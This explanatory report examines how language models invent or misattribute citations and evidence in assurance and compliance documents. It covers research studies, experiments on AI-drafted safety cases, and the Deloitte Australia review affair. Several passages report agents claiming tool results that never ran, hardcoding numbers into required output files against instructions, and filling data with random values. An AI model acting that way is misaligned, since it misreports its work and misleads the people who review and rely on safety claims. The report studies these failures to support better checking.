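A manufacturer's test reports are a harder case than recent papers because they are normally confidential, so a model's training text is unlikely to include them even once. Unless someone supplies the reports or a list of them, a model asked for a report number can respond correctly only by leaving it blank. Results are easy to invent because a model can learn from textbooks and published analyses what failure rate a fault tree usually yields, then write a believable one for a pump that nobody has analysed.

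Standards bodies sell many standards under copyright, so the full text may be scarce in training data, while guides, course notes and sales pages that mention the title are plentiful. A model may therefore reliably reproduce a standard's title and general subject but get the clause number wrong. New editions can also renumber clauses, which leaves several numbers in circulation for one requirement. This explanation of clause-number errors remains an inference from how models learn, because the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Naboulsi measured references to papers and court cases.

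The structure of an assurance document adds to the pressure to cite evidence. Every GSN circle needs a reference, and a compliance template may have an "Evidence" column beside every requirement. When an engineer tells a model to complete the template, an empty cell has much the same effect as Naboulsi's request for at least two citations. Filling every cell satisfies the instruction, so a draft with twelve blank cells looks unfinished.

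It may help to tell a model explicitly that it can leave a gap. Naboulsi also tried a prompt that described uncertainty as better than a wrong citation, and the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% under the neutral prompt to 32%. Some correct citations presumably disappeared too.

### What search changes

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the results along with the request. The model can then copy a title and number from a real document, which removes the main reason for inventing them. But the search may return the wrong document. A query about the pump's delivery accuracy could easily bring up TR-067, a genuine report with a suitable result, but for the older firmware. A model may also write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite the search result that looks closest, even though the sentence did not come from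 that source.

Legal research tools were an early example of systems that search a database of real sources, in this case court cases, before answering. Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that leading tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These rates cover hallucinations of all kinds, not only invented cases, and describe products of that time.

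More recent figures for general web search come from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), which tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems gave as citations. Rao and colleagues counted an address as hallucinated if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. By this test, 3% to 13% of addresses had probably never existed. The test can wrongly count a real page as hallucinated if the archive missed it, but Rao and colleagues consider their rates conservative overall.

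Systems that carry out many searches and write a long report hallucinated 10.7% of addresses on average, compared with 4.8% for those that search once. The two long-report systems differed widely. Google's had the highest rate of all the systems, 13.3%, and gave 113 addresses per question, while OpenAI's rate was 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's system is more likely to cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect the internal workings of either product.

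A model with search can still write a reference from memory. For four of the OpenAI models, every web address that failed appeared to be invented. If the addresses had come from a search index, one would expect a few to belong to real pages that had since gone offline. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the earth sciences, describes a more direct check. In one literature-review session, 7 of the 21 document identifiers the agent cited had not appeared in any search result it received.

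Search seems to have made wholly invented sources less common. In a separate test, Rao and colleagues checked 168,021 web addresses from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 4% and 9% failed to open, and some of those were real pages that had gone offline. When the models could check their links before answering, failures fell below 1%. Zhao and colleagues tested models without search and could confirm fewer than half of each model's references. The two studies used different questions and different tests, so the gap between their results only roughly indicates how much search helps.

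A working link is weaker evidence than these rates might suggest, because Rao and colleagues did not test whether the linked pages supported the text. A web search also cannot find a confidential test report. If a company connects the drafting tool to its own files instead, the likely error is picking the wrong item from them.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines a close equivalent in research papers written by AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a code runner. The agents had run experiments and saved the results, so human annotators could trace 256 numerical claims from 18 papers back to the underlying files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files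 would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed values. The sample is small and comes from a single benchmark, but the agents made the same error as in the TR-067 example, even though they had the right evidence.

### Tests that an agent never ran

An agent can also report work that nobody did. It normally operates in a loop in which the model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software (the harness) runs the tool and adds its output to the text, and the model continues from there. Tool output, like a reference, is text in a familiar format, so if the harness does not interrupt the model after the request, the model can write a plausible result itself.

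*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) documents how agents can report results from tools that never ran. The study re-examined 33,583 recorded runs by 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The harness, the software connecting the models to the tools, had no setting to stop a model once it had requested a tool, and it checked for a final answer before anything else. When a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same response, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the tool. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs.

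Gurram attributes most of the false results to the harness, so the rates should not be applied to other systems, and a better harness would probably prevent many of these cases. The false results were hard to spot from the answer alone. Three people labelled 100 of the runs as correct or incorrect, using a description of each task but not the correct values. In eight runs, the agent described a plausible result without using any tool, and most of the labellers accepted it.

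Language models can also invent evidence when a tool runs but fails. In *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce physics papers, agents repeatedly wrote reasonable simulation code that crashed, failed to settle on an answer or ran too slowly. Instead of finding the fault, they filled the required output file with values from a simplified formula or with numbers typed directly into the code. The task instructions prohibited this, but the agents drifted away from them over long runs of coding and debugging. Because the files had the required format, the invention was difficult to detect from them alone.

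An agent told to run the pump's door test on a simulator could produce an invented TR-118 in the same way. Similarly, agents working with climate data in *From FAIR to AWARE* filled variables named as model output with random numbers after a download failed. In early development, some also published invented climate averages with high stated confidence and cited real datasets that were not used to produce them.

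## What experiments on AI-drafted assurance cases have tested

The studies of invented references covered published papers, web pages and court cases. Researchers have also tested language models on assurance cases, but they have mostly measured how closely the output resembles something a person wrote. In the main experiments, no one reported how many of the cited evidence items existed or how many supported the claims above them.

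### The NASA survey

Graydon and Lehman surveyed this research in 2025 to find out whether there was "any science behind the buzz" about AI in certification. They found 14 works: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed using models to generate arguments or parts of them, six to generate defeaters (reasons why an argument might fail), and four to translate parts of an argument into a formal notation. Some proposed more than one use. Eight of the 14 described a study of whether the proposed use works.

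Four works quizzed the model. One group asked 13 knowledge questions, such as how many elements a goal structure has, and made six requests for small pieces of GSN, such as a goal with two sub-goals. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals available online, so a model can answer correctly by repeating its training text. They also see a confusion between a representation and the thing it represents. A model that correctly says a GSN circle holds a reference to evidence may still cite nonexistent reports in its own circles.

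Six works tested whether a model could replicate something people had already written. In one, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors rated each answer as a complete match, a partial match or no match. The researchers reported that the model completely identified more than half of the defeaters. Other researchers complained that the model produced the wrong number of defeaters, and Graydon and Lehman ask what the right number would be.

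Graydon and Lehman object to replication studies mainly because the examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model may have reproduced an answer it had already seen. The examples were also small. A real aircraft project has to follow long-standing standards for system development, safety assessment and software, and academic examples leave out most of what those standards require. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any domain.

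The remaining kind of study compares models or prompts to see which works best. Researchers usually judge the output against a human-written example, so the same objections apply. Even the model that comes closest to the example may not produce a draft that is good enough to use.

Graydon and Lehman then went through the safety process and listed 14 questions that the studies leave open. One is how a language model would affect the quality of evidence citations. Others are whether drafters would still notice counterevidence, look for more evidence when they need it, and recognise when a quirk of the system calls for different evidence. The infusion pump's rewritten motor control is such a quirk, and an engineer who knows about it will want a new delivery test. A model following the usual argument for pumps may cite the old test instead. The remaining questions cover system design and its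 oversight, the readability and depth of the argument, familiarity to readers, good practice, counterarguments, assessment, and the total cost of certification.

They conclude that the studies had not shown the tools to be effective and that the tools remain "experimental". Several later or fuller experiments show in more detail what researchers have measured.

### Filling in a pattern for a self-driving car

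An assurance case pattern is a reusable argument with placeholders, such as "[system] meets [safety requirement]". An engineer instantiates the pattern by replacing the placeholders with details of one system. *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (Odu, Belle and Wang, 2025) tested whether a model could do this for an open-source self-driving system made by the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers used a method from their group's earlier work, in which a model receives a pattern as structured text, with rules for reading it, and writes the finished case.

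They first wrote a safety case by hand for the component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. This required 16 artefacts, including a hazard analysis, descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and several sets of safety requirements. The case has 38 GSN elements, including 15 goals, six strategies and five solutions (the circles that cite evidence).

They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the same safety case using two prompts, running each five times. The bare prompt only named the component and asked for a safety case as a tree. The full prompt added the pattern, an explanation of GSN, a worked example from another machine-learning system, and information about Baidu Apollo that included artefacts from the manual work. The table gives the average similarity between the model's drafts and the human case, where 1 is a perfect match.

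| Measure | Full prompt | Bare prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (identical text) | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU (shared runs of words) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Semantic similarity (closeness in meaning, as estimated by software) | 0.82 | 0.212 |

The full prompt clearly produced drafts closer to the human-written case. Some of the gain was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had written the human case from the same pattern they gave the model, so any fixed wording in the pattern would appear in both.

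These measures cannot distinguish a false citation from any other difference in wording. Suppose a human-written case for the infusion pump reads "Test report TR-108 shows that flow stops within half a second of the door opening", and a model's draft has the same sentence with TR-118. The draft sentence would score about 0.82 on the standard version of BLEU, which compares runs of up to four words. That is far above the 0.47 that GPT-4o averaged with the full prompt, even though TR-118 does not exist. Exact match would count the sentence as a mismatch, but it would also count one with the right report number and "halts" instead of "stops" as a mismatch.

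The human case is also a doubtful standard for evidence. Odu and colleagues built it from public code and research papers, without access to driving or simulation data, and acknowledge that the experts who developed Baidu Apollo have not reviewed it. They list integration test results "indicating satisfactory system safety" among its artefacts, but do not explain who ran the tests or give the results. They leave the log of erroneous behaviour out of the argument because they assume that nobody has detected any in the component. One requirement limits the average error in an obstacle's predicted position to a millimetre, which seems implausibly strict for a prediction about traffic.

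Two of the researchers rated the human case on nine criteria, such as clarity, ambiguity and correct use of GSN, and gave it an average of 1.28, where 1 is best. The criteria include whether the case considers counter-evidence, but not whether each cited item exists. A model that copied the human case word for word would get a perfect score on all three measures, and its draft would cite the same unexplained test results.

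Odu and colleagues do not report checking the evidence cited in GPT-4o's drafts either, but they plan a study in which people will assess the drafts. Their results support the narrower conclusion that, when given a pattern and the project information, GPT-4o can fill in the pattern much as its designers would.

### Comparing the structure of human and model cases

The group's earlier study of patterns covered systems from several fields. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) reused that study's data, which included 185 cases drafted by GPT-4o and five written by people. They point out that the original comparison pooled the text of all the elements and ignored how the elements connect. A draft could therefore score well even if it placed correct sentences under the wrong goals.

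To compare structure, the researchers treated each assurance case as a graph, with links connecting its elements (claims, strategies and evidence). The drafts in the data had no links, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to infer them. They then paired each element of the human case with a similar element of the draft and counted how many links between paired elements appeared in both. The F1 score combines the share of the draft's links that are also in the human case with the share of the human case's links that the draft reproduces. It averaged 0.50 for these cases and 0.18 for a second set of 32 drafts and two human cases.

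Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the drafts capture content more reliably than structure, because 75% of the human elements in the first set and 99% in the second had a partner in the draft. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the formula uses the best available pairing and sets no minimum similarity, so partners may have little in common. The average text similarity they report is only about 0.11 in the first set and 0.04 in the second. The percentages also closely follow the length of the drafts relative to the human cases. In the second set, the drafts averaged 16 elements and the human cases 11.5, so there were usually enough draft elements to give every human one a partner. In the first set, the drafts averaged 17 elements and the human cases 24, a ratio of about 71%.

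The researchers also trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell human cases from GPT-4o's, and it reached an F1 of about 0.94. The collection has 217 cases by GPT-4o and 46 by people, but 39 of the human ones are arguments about drones in a tree format other than GSN. With only seven human cases in GSN, it is hard to know whether the classifier detected GPT-4o's drafting or other differences between the collections. The links that GPT-4o added later may also have raised its score.

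Ikhwantri and Marijan suggest using the classifier to flag generated arguments for closer inspection, but stress that their methods do not directly assess quality. Nobody in this study looked up the evidence either. A flag on the infusion pump's draft would apply equally to the correct citations and to TR-118.

### Turning real claims into logic

Most of these experiments used examples written for research papers, but Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, used 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases to test whether a model could translate them into a form that software can reason about. Google's Gemini Pro turned each claim into a subject-verb-object triple. For instance, "The alarm meets the loudness requirement" would become (alarm, meets, loudness requirement).

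Gemini Pro then translated each triple back into English so that it could be compared with the original claim. In 101 cases (35%) the two matched directly, and in 148 (52%) the wording differed slightly but the meaning was the same. In the other 36 (13%) the translation changed or lost some of the meaning. The phrase "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" was reduced to "complexities", and one claim lost the clause "necessary to support safe operations". Internal and external conditions became "postulated" conditions, a word the model appears to have introduced.

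Translating a triple back into a sentence can miss an error. Bloomfield gives the example of a claim that reads only "Threat assessment by system architecture". The phrase has no verb, so the model has to add one. The right choice might be "is performed", meaning that someone carried out the assessment. If the model adds "is adequate" instead, the triple means that the assessment was good enough. The model then faithfully translates this wrong triple back as "the threat assessment is adequate". Since the original had no verb to contradict the new sentence, a reader may mistake it for a harmless completion.

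The check therefore mainly tests whether the model can translate its own triple consistently. Bloomfield sorted the claims using the same comparison, so 36 may be too low.

A similar change in an evidence citation would make it misattributed. For example, a draft might cite a record that a threat assessment took place as evidence that the assessment was adequate. The record is real, but it may not support that claim. Bloomfield recommends having people review incomplete or complicated claims before translation, banning abbreviations that were not in the original, and using a richer format than triples. He did not test whether the claims were true or examine the evidence supporting them.

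In another trial, he asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for possible defeaters to claims from an engineering project's report. Both warned that traceability links between documents might be missing or incorrect. That warning is sensible for almost any project, but someone still has to check the links to find out whether it applies. The models identified the general class of the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, but missed the specific defeater.

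### The argument for using models as drafters

Four premises recur in arguments for drafting assurance cases with language models: writing the cases by hand is expensive, human authors make mistakes, models can quickly produce a plausible structure, and a person will review the result before anyone relies on it. All four are reasonable, but the experiments support some better than others.

Odu and colleagues note that a safety case for a complex system often takes several months, and six of the 14 works in NASA's survey give cost as a motive for automation. The Baidu Apollo study does not report how long the manual or automated version took, and its better drafts depended on a hazard analysis and other artefacts that the researchers had already prepared by hand. Graydon and Lehman argue that gathering data and thinking about it are the expensive parts, and ask how much a project can save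 by automating "some typing". The time reviewers spend checking citations that the drafter never looked up also reduces any saving.

Some of that effort is useful in itself. Bloomfield distinguishes people who produce a good safety case despite struggling from people who produce one because they struggled. He connects the second kind with British nuclear regulation, where an organisation uses safety cases to show that it understands its plant. An engineer might spend an afternoon looking for the pump's door test and learn that nobody has done it, but may never look if a model has filled in "TR-118".

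Human error is the most common motive for using models, and in 12 of the 14 works the researchers hope that models will do the job better. People do make mistakes, as the Nimrod safety case shows, but finding out whether models make fewer or less serious ones requires counting the errors of both. The replication studies don't do this because they treat the human text as the correct answer. Odu and colleagues ask whether a model can outperform human experts, but a model gets the best score on their measures by copying the experts exactly. Graydon and Lehman add that there are other ways to help people avoid mistakes, such as giving them good argument patterns and checklists of common defeaters.

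The premise about structure has the most support, at least when the model receives a pattern to follow. Even then, the drafts in Ikhwantri and Marijan's larger set shared only about half of their links with the human cases. That doesn't necessarily make the drafts worse, since two competent engineers might also organise an argument differently. A more serious problem is that plausible structure makes false evidence harder to notice. Reviewers would become suspicious if a model always put its citations under the wrong claims.

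The argument depends on review, because the other premises allow for errors that someone must catch. Yet none of these experiments measured how many false citations reviewers would find in a model's draft. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a machine differs from writing, and that researchers do not know how well people supervise machines. Bloomfield's list of risks includes reduced scrutiny and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

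### Drafting from supplied evidence

Proponents can reply that these experiments test a poor way of using the technology. Instead of asking a model to write a safety case from memory, a company can give it the project's real test reports and let it cite only those, much as the vendor Parasoft proposes in its response to the NASA survey. The difference between the results of the two Baidu Apollo prompts suggests that supplying project information matters a great deal.

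Some assurance tools already start from the evidence. *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* describes ArcCert, which Lockheed Martin began introducing under a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. ArcCert collects software artefacts from the start of a project and builds the assurance case from them step by step. Bloomfield describes Synthesis Assistant, a research tool that works from a top-level claim, a system description, a list of available evidence and a set of "theories", which are reusable rules for breaking down a certain kind of claim. The tool assembles the argument by logical reasoning and can report any evidence it has not used. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to the system.

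A drafting tool that can cite only from a list of real items cannot cite the invented TR-118 unless someone has added it to the list. This restriction would substantially improve drafts by preventing the most blatant fabrications, but the tool could still cite TR-067 or describe the planned dosing test as complete. Reviewers would have fewer false citations to find, but a larger share of those would point to real reports that do not support the claim.

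The models in these tests are old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Bloomfield notes that models have since become significantly more capable. Newer models with search invent far fewer web addresses when they can check their links, so current tools should not be assumed to share GPT-4o's weaknesses. But if researchers compare a newer model's drafts with a small published example, a high score still won't show whether the evidence is real. Evaluation methods are also developing, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) proposes one for nuclear safety documents.

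Graydon and Lehman give good reasons to think that these tools could reduce safety or fail to save money, but they do not claim to have observed either outcome. They call for experiments on how well people supervise the tools. One useful experiment would give two groups of engineers the same project records, with several test reports deliberately missing or out of date. One group would write the safety case by hand, and the other would edit a model's draft. Researchers could then count the false citations left in each group's final version and include checking time in the cost.

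## Published assurance and compliance documents with false evidence

The experiments on AI-drafted assurance cases did not count false citations, so evidence of how such citations reach clients comes mostly from published documents that outsiders have checked. The fullest record is of a review that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government in 2025. Two departments have since released much of their correspondence with the firm under freedom of information law.

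### The Targeted Compliance Framework review

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules and software that penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations, often by suspending their payments. It issued nearly 350,000 suspensions in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Greens, an Australian political party. The subject was sensitive because an earlier automated scheme, Robodebt, had unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare.

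DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to carry out an "independent assurance review" of the framework, which included comparing the software's code with legislation and policy. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance dated 18 June 2025 and a final report dated 4 July. The Statement, published as DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, lists six kinds of material Deloitte drew on: legislation, the IT system, programme documents, staff interviews, comparisons with similar programmes, and academic literature.

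Most of the known errors concern the literature and the law. The table gives seven examples from papers released by DEWR (2025). Those papers include a journalist's questions and the department's own check of the footnotes. The last column applies the five conditions for a sound citation. *Amato* was a Federal Court case about a debt raised under Robodebt.

| What Deloitte cited | What the journalist or the department found | Kind of failure |
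|---|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* | She confirmed that it does not exist | Fabricated |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from the social security system | No such article | Fabricated |
| Paragraphs 25 and 26 of *Amato*, with a quotation from "Justice Davis" | Justice Davies's orders contain neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers | Fabricated |
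| Sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act | No such sections | Fabricated, unless the numbers are garbled |
| *Amato*, with the case number [2021] FCA 1019 | The number belongs to an unrelated migration case | Garbled |
| An article by Terry Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" | Carney has an article in that issue of the journal, under another title | Garbled, and possibly misattributed |
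| A 2014 speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" | There is a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes; the department could not find the speech | Garbled or fabricated |

The department's checker flagged more than 40 entries in the final report's footnotes. Many had only a wrong date or a misspelled name, but the checker also could not find about ten works that the journalist had not asked about. A work that can't be found may still exist, especially if it is an old factsheet or policy brief.

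### How the errors got in

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Deloitte had used generative AI for two purposes that news coverage has often confused.

DEWR had agreed to the first use. Deloitte analysed the framework's code with tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ran on the department's cloud account. Deloitte did not blame these tools for the errors.

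After finishing the review, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house assistant, to prepare the documents for publication. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The team asked the tools to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to "complete and format" a source list and draft citations according to a style guide. Deloitte's investigation concluded that using the tools at this stage had produced the false citations.

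On this account, the team gave the model a list of real sources, as advocates of drafting from supplied evidence recommend. The instruction to complete the citations may have undone the benefit of that list. Legal citations normally include page numbers, and if a draft citation lacked them, the model could complete it only by finding them or making them up. The final report gives six different page references for the nonexistent Burton Crawford book.

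Deloitte's explanation fits some errors better than others. A formatting tool could plausibly garble the title of Carney's article while keeping the journal and issue correct. It is less likely to have produced a whole book or a judge's words, unless the source list was incomplete or the tool ignored it. Two footnotes also contain the name of a government website repeated after a plus sign and a number, which looks like leftover text from the source labels in a ChatGPT search answer. That would suggest that someone used the chatbot to find sources as well as to format them. The source list would help settle this, but it is not in the released correspondence.

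### Two reviews that missed them

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had reviewed the AI output before using it and had corrected some errors but not all. DEWR also looked at the footnotes before accepting the final report. On 1 July, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues", nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The footnotes for the Burton Crawford book contained no link, so checking links missed these invented references.

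Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's report and alerted the media. In an Associated Press article carried by Newsday (2025), he said he knew at once that the Burton Crawford book was either a hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". Burton Crawford was a colleague at his university, and the title was outside her field. According to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI*, he was also concerned that the report used colleagues' books to support conclusions inconsistent with their work.

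The *Australian Financial Review* put the first questions to DEWR and Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the final report. Rudge needed no special access or software, but he had to know who had written what in a small academic field. An official without that knowledge would have had to search for each book by name.

Even the department's later footnote-by-footnote check was inconsistent. The checker flagged a wrong report number for an Ombudsman's investigation three times but passed the same mistake twice. The checker also passed a Carney article that the final report and the Statement attributed to different law journals. These slips are minor, but the checker was looking specifically for citation errors. The released check records only whether each source exists and has the right details, and has no column for whether the source supports the sentence that cites it.

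### Deloitte's changing account

Deloitte defended the report within hours of the first enquiry. In a draft media statement, it said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources" and that the content of each article was accurate. DEWR declined Deloitte's request to approve the statement. That evening, Deloitte wrote to DEWR that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list and in no way affected the report's substance.

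Five days later, the newspaper asked about the invented quotation from *Amato*. The quotation was in the body of the report, so the assurance that only footnotes and references were affected was wrong.

In its letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said it had told DEWR the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, disputed this in a letter dated 8 September, released by DEWR (2025). She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for "poorly transcribed citations and references" but had never told DEWR that generative AI was responsible, and she asked Deloitte to correct the record. She also noted that Deloitte had admitted not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

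Deloitte's description of its internal review changed too. On 2 September, it said that staff had reviewed the AI output in accordance with their training and the firm's policies. On 14 October, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two statements may refer to different stages of review, but a client who had only the first would have believed that the errors had occurred despite a sound process.

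### The corrected report and the refund

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a further review, and on 26 September the firm sent DEWR new versions of both documents. It had corrected citations, revised the summary of *Amato*, edited the text for clarity and added a disclosure about the AI tools used to analyse the code. Its covering letter does not mention adding a disclosure about MyAssist or ChatGPT, the tools it blamed for the errors. Readers of the news coverage could easily conclude that the disclosed tools had invented the references.

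DEWR published the new final report on 3 October. The notice on its download page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" and did not mention that the account of a court case had also been revised. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", so the chief risk officer's review had evidently not found every error.

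Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 including sales tax. According to the Greens, the Department of Finance told a Senate hearing in October that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587 (roughly US$64,000), about 22% of the A$440,000 contract. The full contract price, equivalent to US$290,000, is wrongly given as the refund in some accounts. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) correctly describes the refund as partial.

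### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte has maintained throughout that the errors did not change its findings or recommendations, and DEWR has accepted this. The defence has three premises:

- The errors are confined to the citations and the summary of one court case.
- The findings rest on other evidence, such as the code, the programme documents and the interviews.
- Deloitte's staff did that other work properly.

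The second premise is plausible for much of the report. The Nightly reports that Deloitte found 370 rules in the software, some of which programmers had added to make it work, with no legal or policy aim. Deloitte could learn this only by examining the system, so the finding does not depend on a made-up book about welfare law. The Greens called the report "wilful negligence" but still relied on its conclusion that Deloitte could not assure the government that the framework complied with the law.

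In reply, Rudge pointed out that, for claims that did cite literature, Deloitte had replaced single false references with several real ones. He reasoned that if an author had based a claim on a particular source, the citation could be corrected by naming that source. Supplying several instead suggests that the claim was never based on any one of them. He told the Associated Press that Deloitte had cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it.

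A list of corrections that Deloitte sent to DEWR on 22 August partly tests this argument, though Deloitte may have changed some entries before publishing the new version. For the garbled Carney reference, Deloitte listed one article by the same author in the same journal issue, as would be expected if somebody had the article and a tool garbled its title.

The other corrections support Rudge's view. Deloitte replaced all six references to the nonexistent Burton Crawford book with the same co-written chapter and gave no page numbers. It replaced the invented Adams article about social security with her article about the structure of the information commissioner's office and a second work by other authors. It introduced the Adams article with "Cf", which writers use to suggest a source for comparison rather than to cite direct support for a point.

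Deloitte had cited a second nonexistent book by Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*. DEWR's checker thought this was a garbled reference to her 2017 book on the Australian constitution, while Deloitte replaced it with a 2020 collection she co-edited. If Deloitte had used a particular book, it should have been able to say which, but DEWR's guess is at least as close to the title first cited as Deloitte's replacement is.

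Rudge's inference is not conclusive. Some points are so well established that any of several works would support them, and an embarrassed author might add extra references to be safe. The claim may then be true, but the original footnote still misled readers by implying that the author had learned the point from a source or at least checked it against one.

Deloitte is right about a finding if its staff can show the evidence they had at the time and the finding follows from that evidence without the false citation. Rudge is right about any claim for which someone had to look for support after the error came to light, so both can be right about different pages of the same report. A GSN diagram would make this easier to check, because a reviewer could remove each circle that cites false evidence and see which claims had lost their support. In its letters, Deloitte asserts that the findings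 survive but does not trace any of them to its evidence.

Deloitte cited Carney's article to support its recommendation to build the system from separate modules. The academic who had contacted the newspaper objected that the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic" because Carney warns that such conditions make a system inflexible, and modular software would allow more individual treatment. That is a reasonable argument for modules, but it is Deloitte's own. By Deloitte's account, Carney identifies the problem but does not recommend modular design.

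The *Amato* quotation is a more serious problem for the defence. The invented words required the decision-maker to establish from evidence that a person owes a debt. Rudge considered this error worse than the false academic references because the report was in effect an audit of legal compliance, and misstating the law could distort the standard that Deloitte applied to the code. The finding would still hold if the principle is correct and Deloitte had other authority for it, but a reader can't tell without seeing that authority.

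The third premise depends on trust, because outsiders cannot inspect the interviews or the code. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces newspaper coverage of the affair, quotes a critic who argues that nobody can trust recommendations built on a flawed and originally undisclosed method. That argument goes too far if it means that one false footnote discredits every test. But Deloitte also used a language model in the code analysis, and says its staff reviewed that output as well as MyAssist's. The released correspondence gives no sign of errors in the code analysis, but also no reason why that review should have worked better than the review of the citations.

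In the corrected Statement of Assurance published by DEWR, Deloitte also kept academic literature on the list of materials it had used. If the literature contributed to the findings, Deloitte needs to explain why errors in it made no difference. Otherwise, listing it made the review look better supported than it was.

### Newfoundland and Labrador, and ENISA

Deloitte's Canadian firm used a similar defence a few weeks later. In May 2025, the province of Newfoundland and Labrador had released a health workforce plan, for which it paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. In November, a local news site, *The Independent*, reported that at least four of the plan's citations were to research papers that did not appear to exist. Its reporter had looked for the papers and contacted researchers named as their authors. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI selectively for a small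 number of citations, but not to write the plan.

The false papers appeared in passages about the costs and effects of staffing policies. Evidence on these questions comes largely from published research, so it is harder than in the Australian case to argue that the real evidence came from somewhere else. The recommendations could still be sound if other studies support them.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has had the same problem, though no consultancy was central to it. German researchers checked the sources in one of its threat reports and found that 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong. The news magazine *Der Spiegel* reported their findings within a few months of the report's publication. A threat report describes current attacks and attackers and does not certify that anyone meets a requirement, but security staff may cite it as evidence to justify their own controls. An error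 in the report could then pass into an assurance document written entirely by people.

About 5% of ENISA's 492 footnotes were wrong, so a casual check could miss the errors. A reviewer who checked 20 footnotes at random would have about a one in three chance of finding no errors. Checking 50 would reduce that chance to about 6%.

### Delve and the SOC 2 allegations

In 2026, anonymous critics of Delve, an American company that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar attestations, published an analysis of leaked reports. They alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical and that the auditors' conclusions had been written in advance. Delve denies the allegations and says that it provides software and templates, while independent auditors examine the evidence and issue the opinions.

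Honest SOC 2 reports can share many paragraphs, because they use standard criteria and companies that buy the same software may run much the same controls. Similar wording alone is therefore weak evidence of fabrication. But an auditor who inspects access records at hundreds of companies should find different systems, different samples and at least occasional exceptions. If the test results were also the same, or existed before the auditor had received any records, it would be hard to believe that the tests took place.

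If the allegation is true, the reports contain fabricated evidence, like the pump's TR-118, though a language model may not have been involved. The near-identical text is more likely to have come from a template with a few fields to fill in, since a model that drafted hundreds of reports separately would probably vary the wording. Searching for nonexistent titles would not expose this kind of fabrication either, so the customer would have to see the auditor's confidential working papers.

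### Engineering, medical, nuclear and environmental filings

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a language model fabricating evidence in a safety case, a medical device submission, a nuclear safety filing or a developer's environmental assessment. Apart from consultancy reports, the best-known cases involve government documents outside these categories, such as South Africa's withdrawn AI policy and the US "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health.

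The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that technical filings are free of the problem. Rudge could catch the false citations in Deloitte's report because the report was public and cited published work by people he knew. A safety case mostly cites internal reports by number, and often neither the case nor the reports are public. A reader outside the company would not recognize a reference such as the infusion pump's TR-118.

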